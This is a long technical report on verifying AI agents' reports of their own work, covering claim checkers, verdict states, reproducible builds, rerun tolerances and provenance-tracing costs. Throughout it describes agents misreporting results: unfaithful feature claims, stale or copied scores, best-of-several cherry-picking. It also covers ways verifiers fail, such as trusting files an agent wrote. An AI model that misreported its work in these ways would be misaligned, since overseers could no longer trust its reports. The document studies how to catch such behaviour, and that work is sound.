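Rules work well for questions with an exact answer, such as whether two hashes match or whether a run started after a change. They give the same answer every time, however confident the agent's report sounds. They also make it practical to check every number. In *Into the Unknown*, the original judge used only about 2.4 criteria per paper to check whether numbers traced to records. The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the rest, though they would need more labelled claims to confirm this.

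Rules are little help in checking what a claim means. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's report with the record of its work. In one case, an agent claimed that a list had infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the discrepancy, which a hash check would have missed because the code's hash would have matched.

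FaithDetector's instructions draw on the types of error that the researchers had found in earlier reports. They compared it with the same model given only a short request to find unfaithful claims, using 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

| Method | Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | Share of unfaithful claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Short request | 78.8% | 59.7% |

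FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) of 93.1%, compared with 80.4% for the short request. Both used the same model, so telling a judge what to look for seems to matter a great deal.

This may help explain why the verifiers in EvidenceNet did so badly. They were weaker models, and each had to assess a whole set of records at once. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Sauron that gives models much narrower questions. One model investigates the agent's work and proposes claims about it, each with a pointer to its source. A program compares exact values with the source, while any claim that needs interpretation goes to a separate model call, which receives only the claim and the cited passage.

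With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron caught 97% of the faults that researchers had planted in the work of personal-assistant agents, and raised false alarms on 2% of clean versions. The best competing method that could read the full record of each run caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%. Replacing Sauron's exact comparisons with model calls barely changed its accuracy. Exact claims were fairly rare in that test, but the result is still evidence that a strong model can compare two values reliably when given nothing else. The better reasons to compare hashes with a rule are that it takes little compute, gives repeatable results and is hard to manipulate.

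Models can also devise checks that nobody wrote in advance. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has language models propose checks, run them and review the results, while ordinary code computes the verdict. The model that writes the acceptance requirements sees the task but not the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't use that account to narrow the requirements. In one case, an agent's program for a matrix calculation had passed a benchmark's official tests, but the system tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the program violated a condition stated in the task.

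Sun and colleagues then used their system to choose among five attempts at the same task. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, it chose a passing attempt 30 times, compared with 24 when the same model simply scored transcripts. In two of the six misses, the system marked failed attempts as verified because its checks relied on files that the agent itself had produced. Any gate that relies on such files could make the same mistake. In two other misses, the system rejected the only correct attempt because it read one requirement too literally, and in the last two it couldn't run the decisive checks.

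It is probably best to let rules decide identity, version and time, and to use a strong model for claims that need interpretation. The model should be able to flag a problem, but not to overrule a failed hash comparison. If the model repeatedly catches the same defect, the team should write a rule that checks for it.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

Claims that fail a check often have a source in the record. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker declined to certify 31 claims in the held-out papers, and human annotators found the right source for 19 of them. In the papers used for development, they found it for 61 of 95. Treating a failed check as proof of an error would therefore have been wrong more often than right. The checker had often found the correct entry but scored it slightly too low, typically because one sentence reported several numbers.

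In EvidenceNet's experiment on misplaced evidence, the rules rejected 36 claims of success. In 18 of those cases the network was working, so the claim was true. The rejections were still correct, because the evidence came from the wrong router or belonged to a different request.

FaithDetector made a similar mistake when an agent claimed that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The file was absent beforehand, and the command, which normally creates it, succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

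A check should return more than "pass" or "fail". *EIO-Agents* (2026), a proposed format for evaluating agents, has separate states for a failed claim, an unresolved claim, invalid evidence, incomplete evidence and an error in the evaluator. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a similar distinction for research claims. If an agent reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points, a log showing a smaller gain contradicts the claim, while a missing log only leaves it unsupported.

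For the claim that model B scores 0.91, the outcomes might be:

| Outcome | What the gate found | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A run on model B scored 0.91 | Accept the claim |
| Contradicted | The run on model B scored 0.88 | Correct the number |
| Stale | The only run tested model A | Evaluate model B |
| Unresolved | The claim cites no run | Find the record or run the evaluation |
| Unprovable | Someone deleted model B before any evaluation | Withdraw the claim and explain why |
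| Check failed | The gate crashed | Repeat the check |

The gate refuses the claim in every row except the first, but only "contradicted" is evidence that the claim is false. Some systems use a single label for these refusals for convenience. Sauron, for example, marks a requirement as unmet if it runs out of time before reaching a decision. That default is sensible when the verdict is used as a training reward, because it avoids rewarding unsupported work, but an unmet verdict doesn't prove that the agent failed.

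Treating unverified claims as false could also teach agents to report too little. Yang and colleagues propose testing a detector on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one that hedges too much. A detector that penalises only false claims would give the last report full marks, even if that report left out progress the user needed to know about.

### What to record beside each claim

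Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success name the artifact or revision it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and anything still unverified. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) also includes the claim's assumptions and a limitation, which states what the evidence does not establish. The fields below draw on both sources and on the run records and labels for reused results from earlier sections. The example is a hypothetical case in which the agent evaluated model B at 11:35.

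| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model B has an accuracy of 0.91 on `test.csv` |
| Object and version | `model.pt`, hash B |
| Evidence | Run `eval2`, with the hash of the `metrics.json` it wrote |
| Conditions | `python eval.py`, the hashes of the script and test data, the software environment and the random seed |
| Times | Run finished at 11:35:40; inputs last compared at 11:50 |
| New or reused | New run |
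| Verdict | Supported, according to the gate's hash comparison |
| Assumptions | The list of inputs is complete |
| Not established | Accuracy on other data, or with other random seeds |

The executor and the gate should fill in as many of these fields as they can, leaving the agent to write the claim and its limitations. The report should also take the number directly from the result file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to prevent most of the misattribution they found, since agents would no longer retype numbers. But a report could still automatically insert a stale 0.91 from the 10:00 file, so the gate still has to compare the model's hash.

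## Running the work again: lessons from reproducible builds

A gate depends on a record of the original run. Someone who doubts the record can run the work again and compare the results. Software developers have done this for years, because most users download a compiled program and can't easily tell whether it came from the published source code.

Members of Debian, a Linux distribution, launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015. Its *Definitions* calls a build *reproducible* if anyone with the same source code, environment and instructions can recreate the chosen artifacts bit for bit. A program's developers choose these artifacts, which are normally the files that people will install, not the build logs.

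An agent's evidence is often a log, so a team comparing runs has to decide which file should match. In the running example, `metrics.json` is a better choice than the text `eval.py` prints, because that text might include how many seconds each batch took, which varies between runs.

### How reproducible and hermetic builds differ

Hermetic execution limits what a step can read, but it doesn't guarantee that the step's output is reproducible. VirtusLab's *2.3.3 Non-Determinism Sources* gives the example of a Bazel step that runs the `date` command and saves the result. The step reads no undeclared file, so a sandbox won't stop it, but each run writes something different. Bazel keeps the first date until something forces the step to run again.

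Two people who evaluate the same model from the same commit have the same `cleaning.py`, so they can get identical files even if nobody has declared that script.

Some sources combine the two ideas. Bazel's *Hermeticity*, for example, defines a hermetic build system as one that always returns the same output for the same source code and configuration.

Neither property makes a program correct. The Cook County evaluation script, with its `pmin` error, could have given the same wrong statistics on every computer that ran it.

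### Why the same inputs give different bytes

Most of the usual causes could affect `metrics.json`:

| Cause | How it could change the file | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The script writes down when it finished | Leave the time out, or use a fixed date |
| Machine details | The script writes the full path of the model, which differs between computers | Write a relative path |
| Ordering | The script lists the scores for each class in whatever order they sit in memory | Sort them first |
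| Randomness | The script tests a random sample of the data | Fix the random seed |

Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps* calls timestamps the biggest source of reproducibility problems. They often end up in files without the developer intending it. The `zip` program, for instance, stores the modification time of each file it packs. In an example from VirtusLab, a build step recreates a file with the same contents and packs it again. The new archive differs from the old one because the modification time has changed, so the next step, which unpacks the archive, has to run again.

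The project's main remedy is an environment variable named `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`. It holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and tools that support it write this date wherever they would otherwise write the current time. The Reproducible Builds (2015) specification recommends using the time when someone last changed the source. If that was 09:00 UTC on 30 November 2026, the setting would be:

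```
SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1796029200
```

Some tools copy the dates of existing files instead of using the current time. They have to replace any build-specific date later than `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` with that value, but can keep older dates. The finished artifact then looks as if the whole build happened instantly at the chosen time.

For tools that ignore the variable, a developer can remove the timestamps after the build or run the tool with `libfaketime`, which returns a fixed date whenever a program asks for the time. Faking the clock can cause problems for programs that measure elapsed time. Reproducible Builds reports that a clash between `libfaketime` and parallel compilation was one cause of differences between Tor Browser builds.

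Removing the differences can take several attempts. VirtusLab describes how the software company Tweag added Coverity, a commercial tool that looks for bugs in code, to a client's Bazel build. Coverity wrote a database containing times, process IDs, the computer's name and full file paths. Tweag reset these fields until the data from two runs matched. The files still differed, because editing a database in place can leave the same data in a different layout. Tweag fixed this by exporting the data and loading it into a new file. Bazel could then reuse earlier results, and the client could check each proposed change instead of waiting for a nightly job that took over 12 hours.

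### How often rebuilt software matches

In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) tested whether old packages from the Nix collection could still be rebuilt byte for byte. They rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the collection, dated July 2017 to April 2023, and compared each output with the copy the project's servers had built and saved at the time.

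More than 99% of the packages in every snapshot built successfully. The share that matched bit for bit ranged from 69% to 91% and mostly rose over the years. The exception was June 2020, when an update to pip, Python's package installer, changed how it compiled files. Only 6% of Python packages matched in that snapshot.

Nix controls inputs unusually well. According to *Nix* (2026), earlier work by the same researchers found that Nix could recreate 99.99% of build environments. Yet even outside the bad snapshot, between 9% and 31% of the outputs differed, partly because Nix's sandbox doesn't hide everything about the computer. For example, a build can still read the operating system's kernel version, and some packages copy a setting that contains the number of processor cores.

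Most of the differences remain unexplained. Malka and colleagues searched automatically for four causes and found at least one in 19.7% of the mismatched packages they could analyse. Build dates were by far the most common cause, at 14.8%. This figure is probably an underestimate, because the search looked for "2024", the year of the rebuilds, and would have missed a date stored as a count of seconds.

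Developers often fix these problems without realising it. Malka and colleagues found no mention of reproducibility in 93 of 100 randomly chosen fixes, and 76 were routine updates. Developers can presumably also break reproducibility without noticing, so a team that depends on matching reruns should regularly check that they still match.

Debian now keeps new packages out of its testing version if it can't reproduce them, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026) announced the policy in May in *bits from the release team*, and said in a follow-up message that maintainers could ask for exceptions.

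Debian's packages go through two kinds of test, one of which is a stress test that rebuilds each package under deliberately different conditions. An undated Reproducible Builds results page for the next Debian release on ordinary 64-bit PCs lists 36,485 packages (95.4%) as reproducible and 1,256 (3.3%) as giving different output. Most of the rest failed to build.

The other test tries to recreate the packages that Debian ships, using a `.buildinfo` file that describes the original build environment. In May 2026, *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reported 23,371 matches and 414 failures among packages that run on any type of processor, a success rate of about 98.3%. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported over 98% for every type of processor. Gevers argues that this test matters more to users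 because it covers the files they install. It is also closer to checking an agent's report, which requires recreating one particular result from a description of how the agent got it.

Results are much worse for software that gets less attention. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) compared 1,096 Docker images with rebuilt versions. Only 4 had identical files, and only 70 had the same version of every package. In half the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study by Solarin of 2,000 code repositories containing a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building an image. Of these repositories, 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were identical when rebuilt with default settings. Better settings raised the identical share to about 21%.

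An agent's evaluation is probably more like these Dockerfiles than like a Debian package that volunteers have maintained for years. A team that wants to repeat the evaluation later should therefore save the image as well as the instructions for building it.

Even a build that once matched may stop working. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) tested 18,904 versions of open-source Android apps that had all been reproducible in the past. Only 15,831 (83.7%) still built, because the tools and services around them had changed. The Nix packages did far better, partly because Malka and colleagues downloaded saved copies of the original source code and tools. If a rerun of an agent's evaluation crashes a year later, the crash leaves the claim unresolved rather than contradicting it.

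### Independent rebuilders

A *rebuilder* is someone who builds published software again and reports whether the result matches. The Reproducible Builds project's server, rebuilderd, automates this by monitoring a distribution's packages and trying to recreate them. Debian uses it to test the packages it ships.

*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that spreads the work among many Nix users. After each build, its software signs a statement containing hashes of the build instructions and the output, and sends it to a central database. If two builders report the same instructions but different outputs, either the package isn't reproducible or something went wrong with one of the builds. A trial version has collected more than 150,000 reports.

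When several rebuilders get the same result, a user no longer has to trust a single build server. An attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way to get a false result accepted. Google describes a policy that accepts a program only if a minimum number of rebuilders have reproduced it.

The protection depends on the rebuilders being independent. SLSA warns that if they all run the same build software, one flaw in it could let an attacker compromise them all. Agreement also does not protect against malicious source code, since every rebuilder would compile it.

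This is a serious limitation for teams that use one agent to check another. If both agents run the same `eval.py` in the same container image, both will reproduce any error in the script or the image. Matching scores are still useful evidence that the first agent didn't invent or mistype its score. A second implementation of the evaluation would be a better test of whether the score is right.

Matches can also happen by luck. Vagrant Cascadian, a Reproducible Builds contributor, gave the example of a build that writes two items in random order, so any two builds match about half the time. If five rebuilders each tried once, all five would still have a 3% chance (0.5^5) of matching the original. Wheeler (2025), in *Verified vs. Verifiable Reproducible Builds*, replied that a match counts even if it takes several attempts, because the purpose is to show that nobody tampered with the build.

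A matching rerun is convincing for a compiled program, because the file is too long to match by chance. It is less convincing for a score. If an agent makes up an accuracy of 0.91 for a model that scores around 0.90, a rerun could easily give 0.91. Comparing the model's answers on every test question across the two runs would give much stronger evidence than comparing the scores.

### What a matching rerun supports

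Making an artifact reproducible removes the record of when it was produced. If `eval.py` follows `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, the evaluation at 10:00 and a rerun a month later will both write the date of the last change to the source. Reproducible Builds explains that developers used to rely on the build time as a rough guide to which source code and tools had gone into a program. With reproducible builds, that time is meaningless, so the source and tools need to be recorded explicitly.

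Including the date or ID of an agent's run in the output file would make every output different, so both have to come from a record outside the file, such as the executor's signed attestation. The hashes of the inputs can go in the file, because they stay the same when someone repeats the run on the same inputs.

A content hash can't identify the run either. Suppose `metrics.json` contains only the accuracy, and models A and B both score 0.91. Their evaluations then produce identical files, both with hash E. Someone who looks up hash E will find two runs and can't tell from the file which one wrote it. The hash would also be E if the agent had skipped the second evaluation and kept the old file.

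Google ran into an extreme version of this problem. Its build system stored provenance in a database and looked it up by the artifact's hash. Many builds output an empty file, so that file's hash had millions of records. To approve the file, the system had to search them for one that met its policy. When it found none, it could only report that, for example, none of 497,129 records passed, which didn't help anyone fix the failure. Google recommends sending the provenance with the artifact instead. An agent can do the same by citing a run ID next to each score.

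Suppose a reader evaluates model B at 14:00 and gets 0.91. This supports some claims that the agent might have made at 11:30, but not others:

| Agent's claim | Does the rerun support it? |
|---|---|
| Model B scores 0.91 | Yes |
| I evaluated model B after retraining | No, because the agent could have copied the old score |
| I ran the evaluation five times | No, because the rerun adds a run of its own but gives no evidence of earlier ones |
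| This `metrics.json` came from model B | No, because model A produced an identical file |

A gate could accept the score and cite the 14:00 run as evidence. It should still reject the claim that the agent had evaluated model B, unless the executor has a record of that evaluation.

### Setting a tolerance before the rerun

Some researchers have proposed accepting builds that don't match if every difference has a known explanation. Malka and colleagues suggest this may be unnecessary for software packages because so many match exactly. Machine learning work is different because the results themselves often vary.

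One cause is rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and the order in which it adds them can vary. During training, each small difference affects the next update, so two runs can end with noticeably different weights. Language model services also process many users' requests together, which can change the arithmetic enough to change an answer, even when the model is set to always select the most likely next word.

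Some of the work can still be reproduced exactly. If the agent saves the model's answers, anyone can recompute the accuracy from them and should get the same number. Generating the answers again requires a tolerance, and training the model again requires a wider one.

Here is a hypothetical example. An agent reports that model B has an accuracy of 0.910 on 1,000 questions, based on one run. Before the project began, the team had evaluated an earlier model ten times to see how much the score varied:

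```
0.886  0.891  0.883  0.888  0.893
0.887  0.890  0.884  0.889  0.889
```

The standard deviation of these scores, s, is about 0.0031. The team uses it to set the largest difference it will accept between the reported score and a single rerun:

```
tolerance = 2.26 × √2 × s
          = 2.26 × 1.414 × 0.0031
          ≈ 0.010
```

The √2 accounts for variation in both scores. The 2.26 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for having only ten trial runs, and limits false alarms to about one honest claim in 20. A rerun that scores between 0.900 and 0.920 therefore counts as a match.

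The calculation assumes that:

- runs are independent and their scores roughly follow a normal distribution
- model B's scores vary about as much as the earlier model's
- both runs use the same questions, prompts and grading
- the agent reported a typical run and not the best of several

The last assumption is the easiest to break without anyone noticing. The best of five runs is, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.0036 here. That is well within the tolerance, so a single rerun would rarely expose the selection.

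The team should set the tolerance before anyone sees the rerun's result. Otherwise, someone who gets 0.897 can decide afterward that 0.015 was a reasonable margin.

A tolerance also makes a rerun worse at detecting stale results. Suppose the 0.910 actually came from model A. Whether a rerun on model B reveals this depends on how different the two models are:

| Model B's true average | Chance that one rerun falls outside the tolerance |
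|---|---|
| 0.904 | About 7% |
| 0.900 | About 44% |
| 0.895 | About 93% |

These figures assume a true standard deviation of 0.0031 and account for scores on 1,000 questions moving in steps of 0.001. When the two models have similar scores, the rerun will usually appear to confirm a number that came from the wrong model. Comparing the recorded model hash with the current one would catch the error every time, so it makes sense to do that first and then use the rerun to check the score.

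Averaging over more runs helps most if both the agent and the checker do it. If each averages ten runs, the √2 in the formula becomes √(2/10) and the tolerance falls to about 0.003. A stale average of 0.910 would then almost always fail the check if model B's true average was 0.904. If the agent reports only one run, ten reruns by the checker reduce the tolerance only to about 0.007, because the reported score is still noisy.

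A tolerance for small differences between runs can't make up for a change in the thing being tested. If an agent reports that a website was down at 10:00 and a reader finds it working at 14:00, they could both be right. A rerun can't show what happened at 10:00, so the reader needs a record from that time.

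## What the tracking costs

A rerun can take as long as the original work, so it pays to record enough to know when one is unnecessary. Recording has costs of its own, which depend on different things:

| Cost | What makes it larger |
|---|---|
| Slower runs | Many small file operations |
| Storage | Saving the whole history at every step, or keeping every old model |
| Extra reruns | Broad rules about which changes matter |
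| False alarms | Tracking large units, such as whole files |
| Upkeep | Lists of dependencies that people write by hand |
| Reading the records | Giving raw logs to a person or a language model |

Research on provenance mostly measures the slowdown. For teams that use agents, reruns and upkeep probably cost more.

### How much recording slows a run

**Instrumented code** reports its own inputs and outputs, for example through Flowcept's function decorators. *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (2023) tested an early version of Flowcept on the Summit supercomputer, with up to 100,000 tasks on up to 1,680 processor cores. The overhead was usually close to zero, with a maximum of 1.7% when there were many one-second tasks. Flowcept collects its messages in memory and sends them in batches while the work continues. But the test tasks only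 slept, so they didn't compete with Flowcept for the processor.

A real workload gave a similar result. In *Keeping Track of User Steering Actions in Dynamic Workflows* (2019), a sediment simulation used about 17 days of processor time. Recording provenance took 0.3% of the total, and extracting values from the simulation's data took another 1.49%.

This method adds a roughly fixed amount of time to each task. *ProvLight* (2023) measured the overhead of the tool ProvLake at 1.71% for half-second tasks and 0.26% for five-second tasks, or about 9 and 13 milliseconds per task. That delay would be negligible in a six-minute evaluation.

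**User-space tracers** are ordinary programs that watch another program from outside, so the developer doesn't have to change any code. Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, ran five of them on a wide range of workloads, three times each, on a single processor core. This table shows how much longer some of the workloads took with three of the tracers:

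| Workload | fsatrace | strace | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAST, a search for similar genetic sequences | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Data science scripts in Python | 5% | 84% | 346% |
| Compiling with `gcc` | 4% | 206% | 344% |
| Copying files with `cp` | 37% | 380% | 5,791% |
| Geometric mean of all workloads | 0% | 66% | 193% |

With ReproZip, copying files took about 59 times as long. Both strace and ReproZip rely on a Linux feature that switches between the program and the tracer, and ReproZip also saves copies of the files the program uses so that someone can run the program again elsewhere. fsatrace is much faster because it logs from inside the program, by replacing the standard library's file functions with its own. But it doesn't record which programs started which others, and it misses any program that bypasses the library. Grayson and colleagues concluded that all the tracers except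 fsatrace were too slow to leave on permanently.

**Kernel capture** records events in the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files and start processes. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) found that a system called CamFlow added 2% to Linux compile time and 11% to Postmark, a test that imitates an email server. It slowed one operation in the Redis database by 22%. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) also found almost no overhead for compiling Linux, and up to 15% for Postmark.

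Newer tools often use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra processor time this takes. The fastest method added about 8% when a program wrote 50,000 files, 1% when it ran 50,000 short commands, and less than 1% when it made 50,000 web connections. Each test recorded only one kind of event, such as the creation of a file. A staleness check also needs to know which files a run read, so a useful record would take more processor time.

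### Why file operations matter

The tracer does a little extra work each time a program asks the operating system for something. As a rough guide:

```
slowdown ≈ recorded operations per second × extra time per operation
```

CamFlow doubled the time for `stat`, which looks up a file's size and dates, from 0.39 to 0.78 microseconds. A program that makes 1,000 of these calls a second would slow down by only 0.04%, but one that makes 500,000 a second would slow down by about 20%. Starting a new program took 296 microseconds instead of 287, which is only 3% more, although the added time was over 20 times as long as for `stat`.

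This explains why BLAST, which spends most of its time calculating, slows down so much less than `cp`. The formula is only an approximation. Grayson and colleagues found that a few simple factors could not fully explain the differences between workloads, and they recommend testing a tracer on the program it will be used with.

Tracking overhead depends on how many file operations a task performs, so a single percentage can't describe it for all tasks. Training a model for six hours may involve few file operations per second, while an agent that searches a repository, switches Git branches, installs packages and runs hundreds of short tests can generate many.

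### Measurements on agents

The tools AgentSight and AgentLoupe use eBPF to link the instructions an agent gets from its language model to what then happens on the computer. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both tools on similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code.

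| Task | AgentSight in 2025 | AgentSight in 2026 | AgentLoupe in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The 2025 figures are averages of three runs and the 2026 figures are averages of five. An agent can take a different number of steps each time, so some of these differences are probably chance. With one feature turned off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compiling 0.1% faster than it was with no tool. The results suggest that the overhead is below about 10% for this kind of work, but they are too noisy to give a more precise estimate.

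Agents also spend much of their time waiting for a model to respond, which makes the overhead look smaller as a percentage. AgentLoupe added 7.5 seconds, or about 4.5%, to the 167 seconds it took to read a repository. If a faster model cut the task to 90 seconds and the agent performed the same file operations, those 7.5 seconds would be about 8%.

A test without a language model avoids this problem. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times. Their eBPF tool added 0.2% to 3.5% overhead, depending on the computer and on how the tool stored its data. But the tool can't detect file reads made through memory mapping, which some software uses to load large models, so it could miss `model.pt`, the most important input in the running example.

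Older percentages are even harder to apply. The 2017 CamFlow paper notes that researchers had tested earlier systems on anything from a 500 MHz Pentium 3 to a dual-Xeon server, and that each new system tended to record more than the last. Studies also use different measures, since Grayson and colleagues timed how long a program took to finish, while Houssel and colleagues measured processor time.

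AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden record file operations but don't hash the files' contents, so a staleness check adds work. At 1 GB per second, hashing a 10 GB model takes ten seconds. That adds little to a six-minute evaluation, but it would matter if repeated before each of several hundred quick tests. A tool can save time by rehashing the model only when its size or date changes, at the risk of missing a replacement with the same size and date.

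### Storage

Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, often save far more than they need to. In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) gave eight frameworks the same model, tools and tasks, and measured what each left on disk. When the tasks involved answering questions about 600 KB of documents, one framework saved nothing and the others saved 0.32 to 5.10 MB per task.

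Longer tasks made the differences much larger. When an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times, a framework called LangGraph left 323 MB behind. The main reason is that it saves the whole conversation at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *b* bytes, the total is

```
b + 2b + 3b + … + nb = b × n(n + 1) / 2
```

If an agent runs for 200 steps and each step adds 2 KB, saving the full accumulated context at every step takes about 40 MB, not counting the agent's own messages or the database's overhead. Saving each new piece once would take 0.4 MB.

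Yu and colleagues reduced the stored data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 by keeping one copy of each repeated block and referring to it by its hash. All 310 files passed their tests for restoring the original data.

Saving more data doesn't necessarily produce better evidence. OpenAI's framework used 0.33 MB per task, and its records were sufficient to reconstruct the conversation before each model call. LangGraph's records were also sufficient but took up 5.10 MB, while CrewAI's took up 0.32 MB and were not. Even a complete conversation may not show which version of `model.pt` an evaluation read.

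A run record with a dozen file hashes takes only a kilobyte or two, so 10,000 of them would fit in about 20 MB. Old artifacts take up far more space, with 20 versions of a 10 GB model needing 200 GB. Hashes can show that two models differ, but nobody can recover a model from its hash, so it makes sense to keep hashes for every run and models only for results that someone may need to repeat.

### Private information in the records

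Detailed records can expose prompts, customer data, unpublished code and passwords. AgentSight and AgentLoupe read the traffic between the agent and the model in unencrypted form, and both can then send their records to a second language model for analysis. The PROV-AGENT graph from Souza and colleagues also holds prompts and responses alongside the scientific data. Someone who needs access only to check a file version could read all of this information.

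Hashes can also reveal information. If a file contains only "positive" or "negative", anyone with its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. Yu and colleagues recommend adding a secret value before hashing when it would be harmful to reveal that two items are the same. They also recommend keeping different customers' data in separate stores.

Storing duplicate data only once makes deletion harder. If two runs share a block that contains a customer's address, deleting one run removes its reference to the block but not the address itself. The software has to find and remove blocks that no remaining run uses.

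A team can sensibly keep hashes, run IDs and times in a record for years, and put prompts and data in a separate store with restricted access and a short expiry time. A staleness check needs only the long-term record.

### A rerun budget

The 714-pipeline study gives a rough idea of what different rerun rules cost. Suppose that a team's pipeline would need 100 stage runs over some period if every stage ran after every change, and that each run takes six minutes. Applying the study's percentages gives:

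| Rule | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 600 minutes |
| Rerun when a declared dependency changes | About 100 minutes |
| Also rerun when imported code changes | About 110 minutes |
| Also rerun when imported code or the software environment changes | About 157 minutes |
| Use declared dependencies, but rerun everything after an unexplained change | About 328 minutes |

An unexplained change is one to a code, settings or environment file that no stage lists.

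The extra ten minutes for imported code seem worthwhile. The pipelines had about 5.5 stages per commit, so 100 stage runs correspond to about 18 commits. Out of those 18, the declared rule would reuse a stale result in about 0.6 commits on average, compared with fewer than 0.1 when the rule includes imported code. The team therefore spends roughly 20 minutes of computing to avoid each affected commit. Only about a third of the audited cases plausibly changed the output, so avoiding one of those takes about an hour.

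These figures assume that all stages take equally long. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla could not test this, because public repositories don't record running times. The better rule adds about two stage runs. If those are six-hour training runs, they add about 11 hours instead of 11 minutes.

The savings also vary between projects. Among the 22 pipelines with at least five stars on GitHub, the declared rule reran 46.4% of stages, which would take 278 minutes in this example.

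Tracing also adds run time. If a tracer adds 5%, as fsatrace did for Python scripts, the 110 minutes become 116. If it adds 346%, as measured for ReproZip, they become about 490, and most of the saving is lost. Long stages that mainly calculate would probably slow down by much less than 346%.

### False alarms and upkeep

A false alarm wastes little time if it only starts a six-minute rerun, but it wastes more if a developer has to read the change and decide whether it matters. More than half of the stale reuses in the pipeline audit were harmless. After enough warnings about harmless reuses, a developer may start approving them without looking, so it is better to rerun short stages automatically and ask a person only about the long ones.

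Checking the records takes milliseconds, even with hundreds of required results. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla argue that, for a large organisation, keeping the dependency lists complete takes the most work, which is another reason to generate them automatically.

The recording software needs upkeep too. Somebody has to add a decorator to each new function in instrumented code, and kernel tools may need changes when Linux changes. The CamFlow paper reports that the second version of an older system, PASS, took more than two years to develop, and that about a third of the work went into moving it to a newer version of Linux. CamFlow needed only a few hours of work to keep up with several new versions. Research tools may also be hard to install. Grayson and colleagues got nine of the 15 tools that met their criteria to work.

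### Tokens and attention

Records are useful only if a person or a program reads them. In a test on a single attack, AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A session with six agents still left 3,153 events after merging, and few people would read that many to check one score.

A language model can read the records instead, but this takes time and money. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a checker that makes several model calls to decide whether an agent's action is safe. The checker used an average of 3,979 input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) per case, compared with 1,303 for a single direct question. Each case took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware.

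Fixed rules can handle most cases faster than a language model. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), rule-based and statistical checks on an agent's provenance graph took less than 10 milliseconds per task. Checking every action with a language model took 2.4 seconds. The full system used the model for only 3.1% of actions, which brought the average down to 0.073 seconds. A gate for agents' reports could save time in the same way.

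Giving the model less to read also helps. Souza and colleagues have Flowcept send the model a short description of the database instead of the raw records when it answers questions in ordinary English, so the size of the prompt doesn't depend on the number of runs.

### Choosing a level of tracking

Wang and colleagues argue that the right amount of detail depends on what people need the record for. For an agent's results, a reasonable scheme is:

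| Use of the result | What to record | What to do before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory work | Run ID, command, times, and hashes of the main inputs and outputs | Warn the agent if an input has changed |
| Handing the result to another agent | The same, plus every file the run read, the software environment, and whether the result is new or reused | Compare the hashes again and refuse a mismatch |
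| Release or publication | The same, signed by the executor, plus saved copies of the model, data and container image | Run the evaluation again in a sandbox, and have someone else repeat it |

During exploratory work, an agent may run hundreds of tests and discard most of the results. Full tracing would slow it down for little benefit, but the executor should always save the basic hashes. A score from the morning's experiments can end up in the afternoon's report, and if the agent has overwritten the model by then, it is too late to compute the model's hash.

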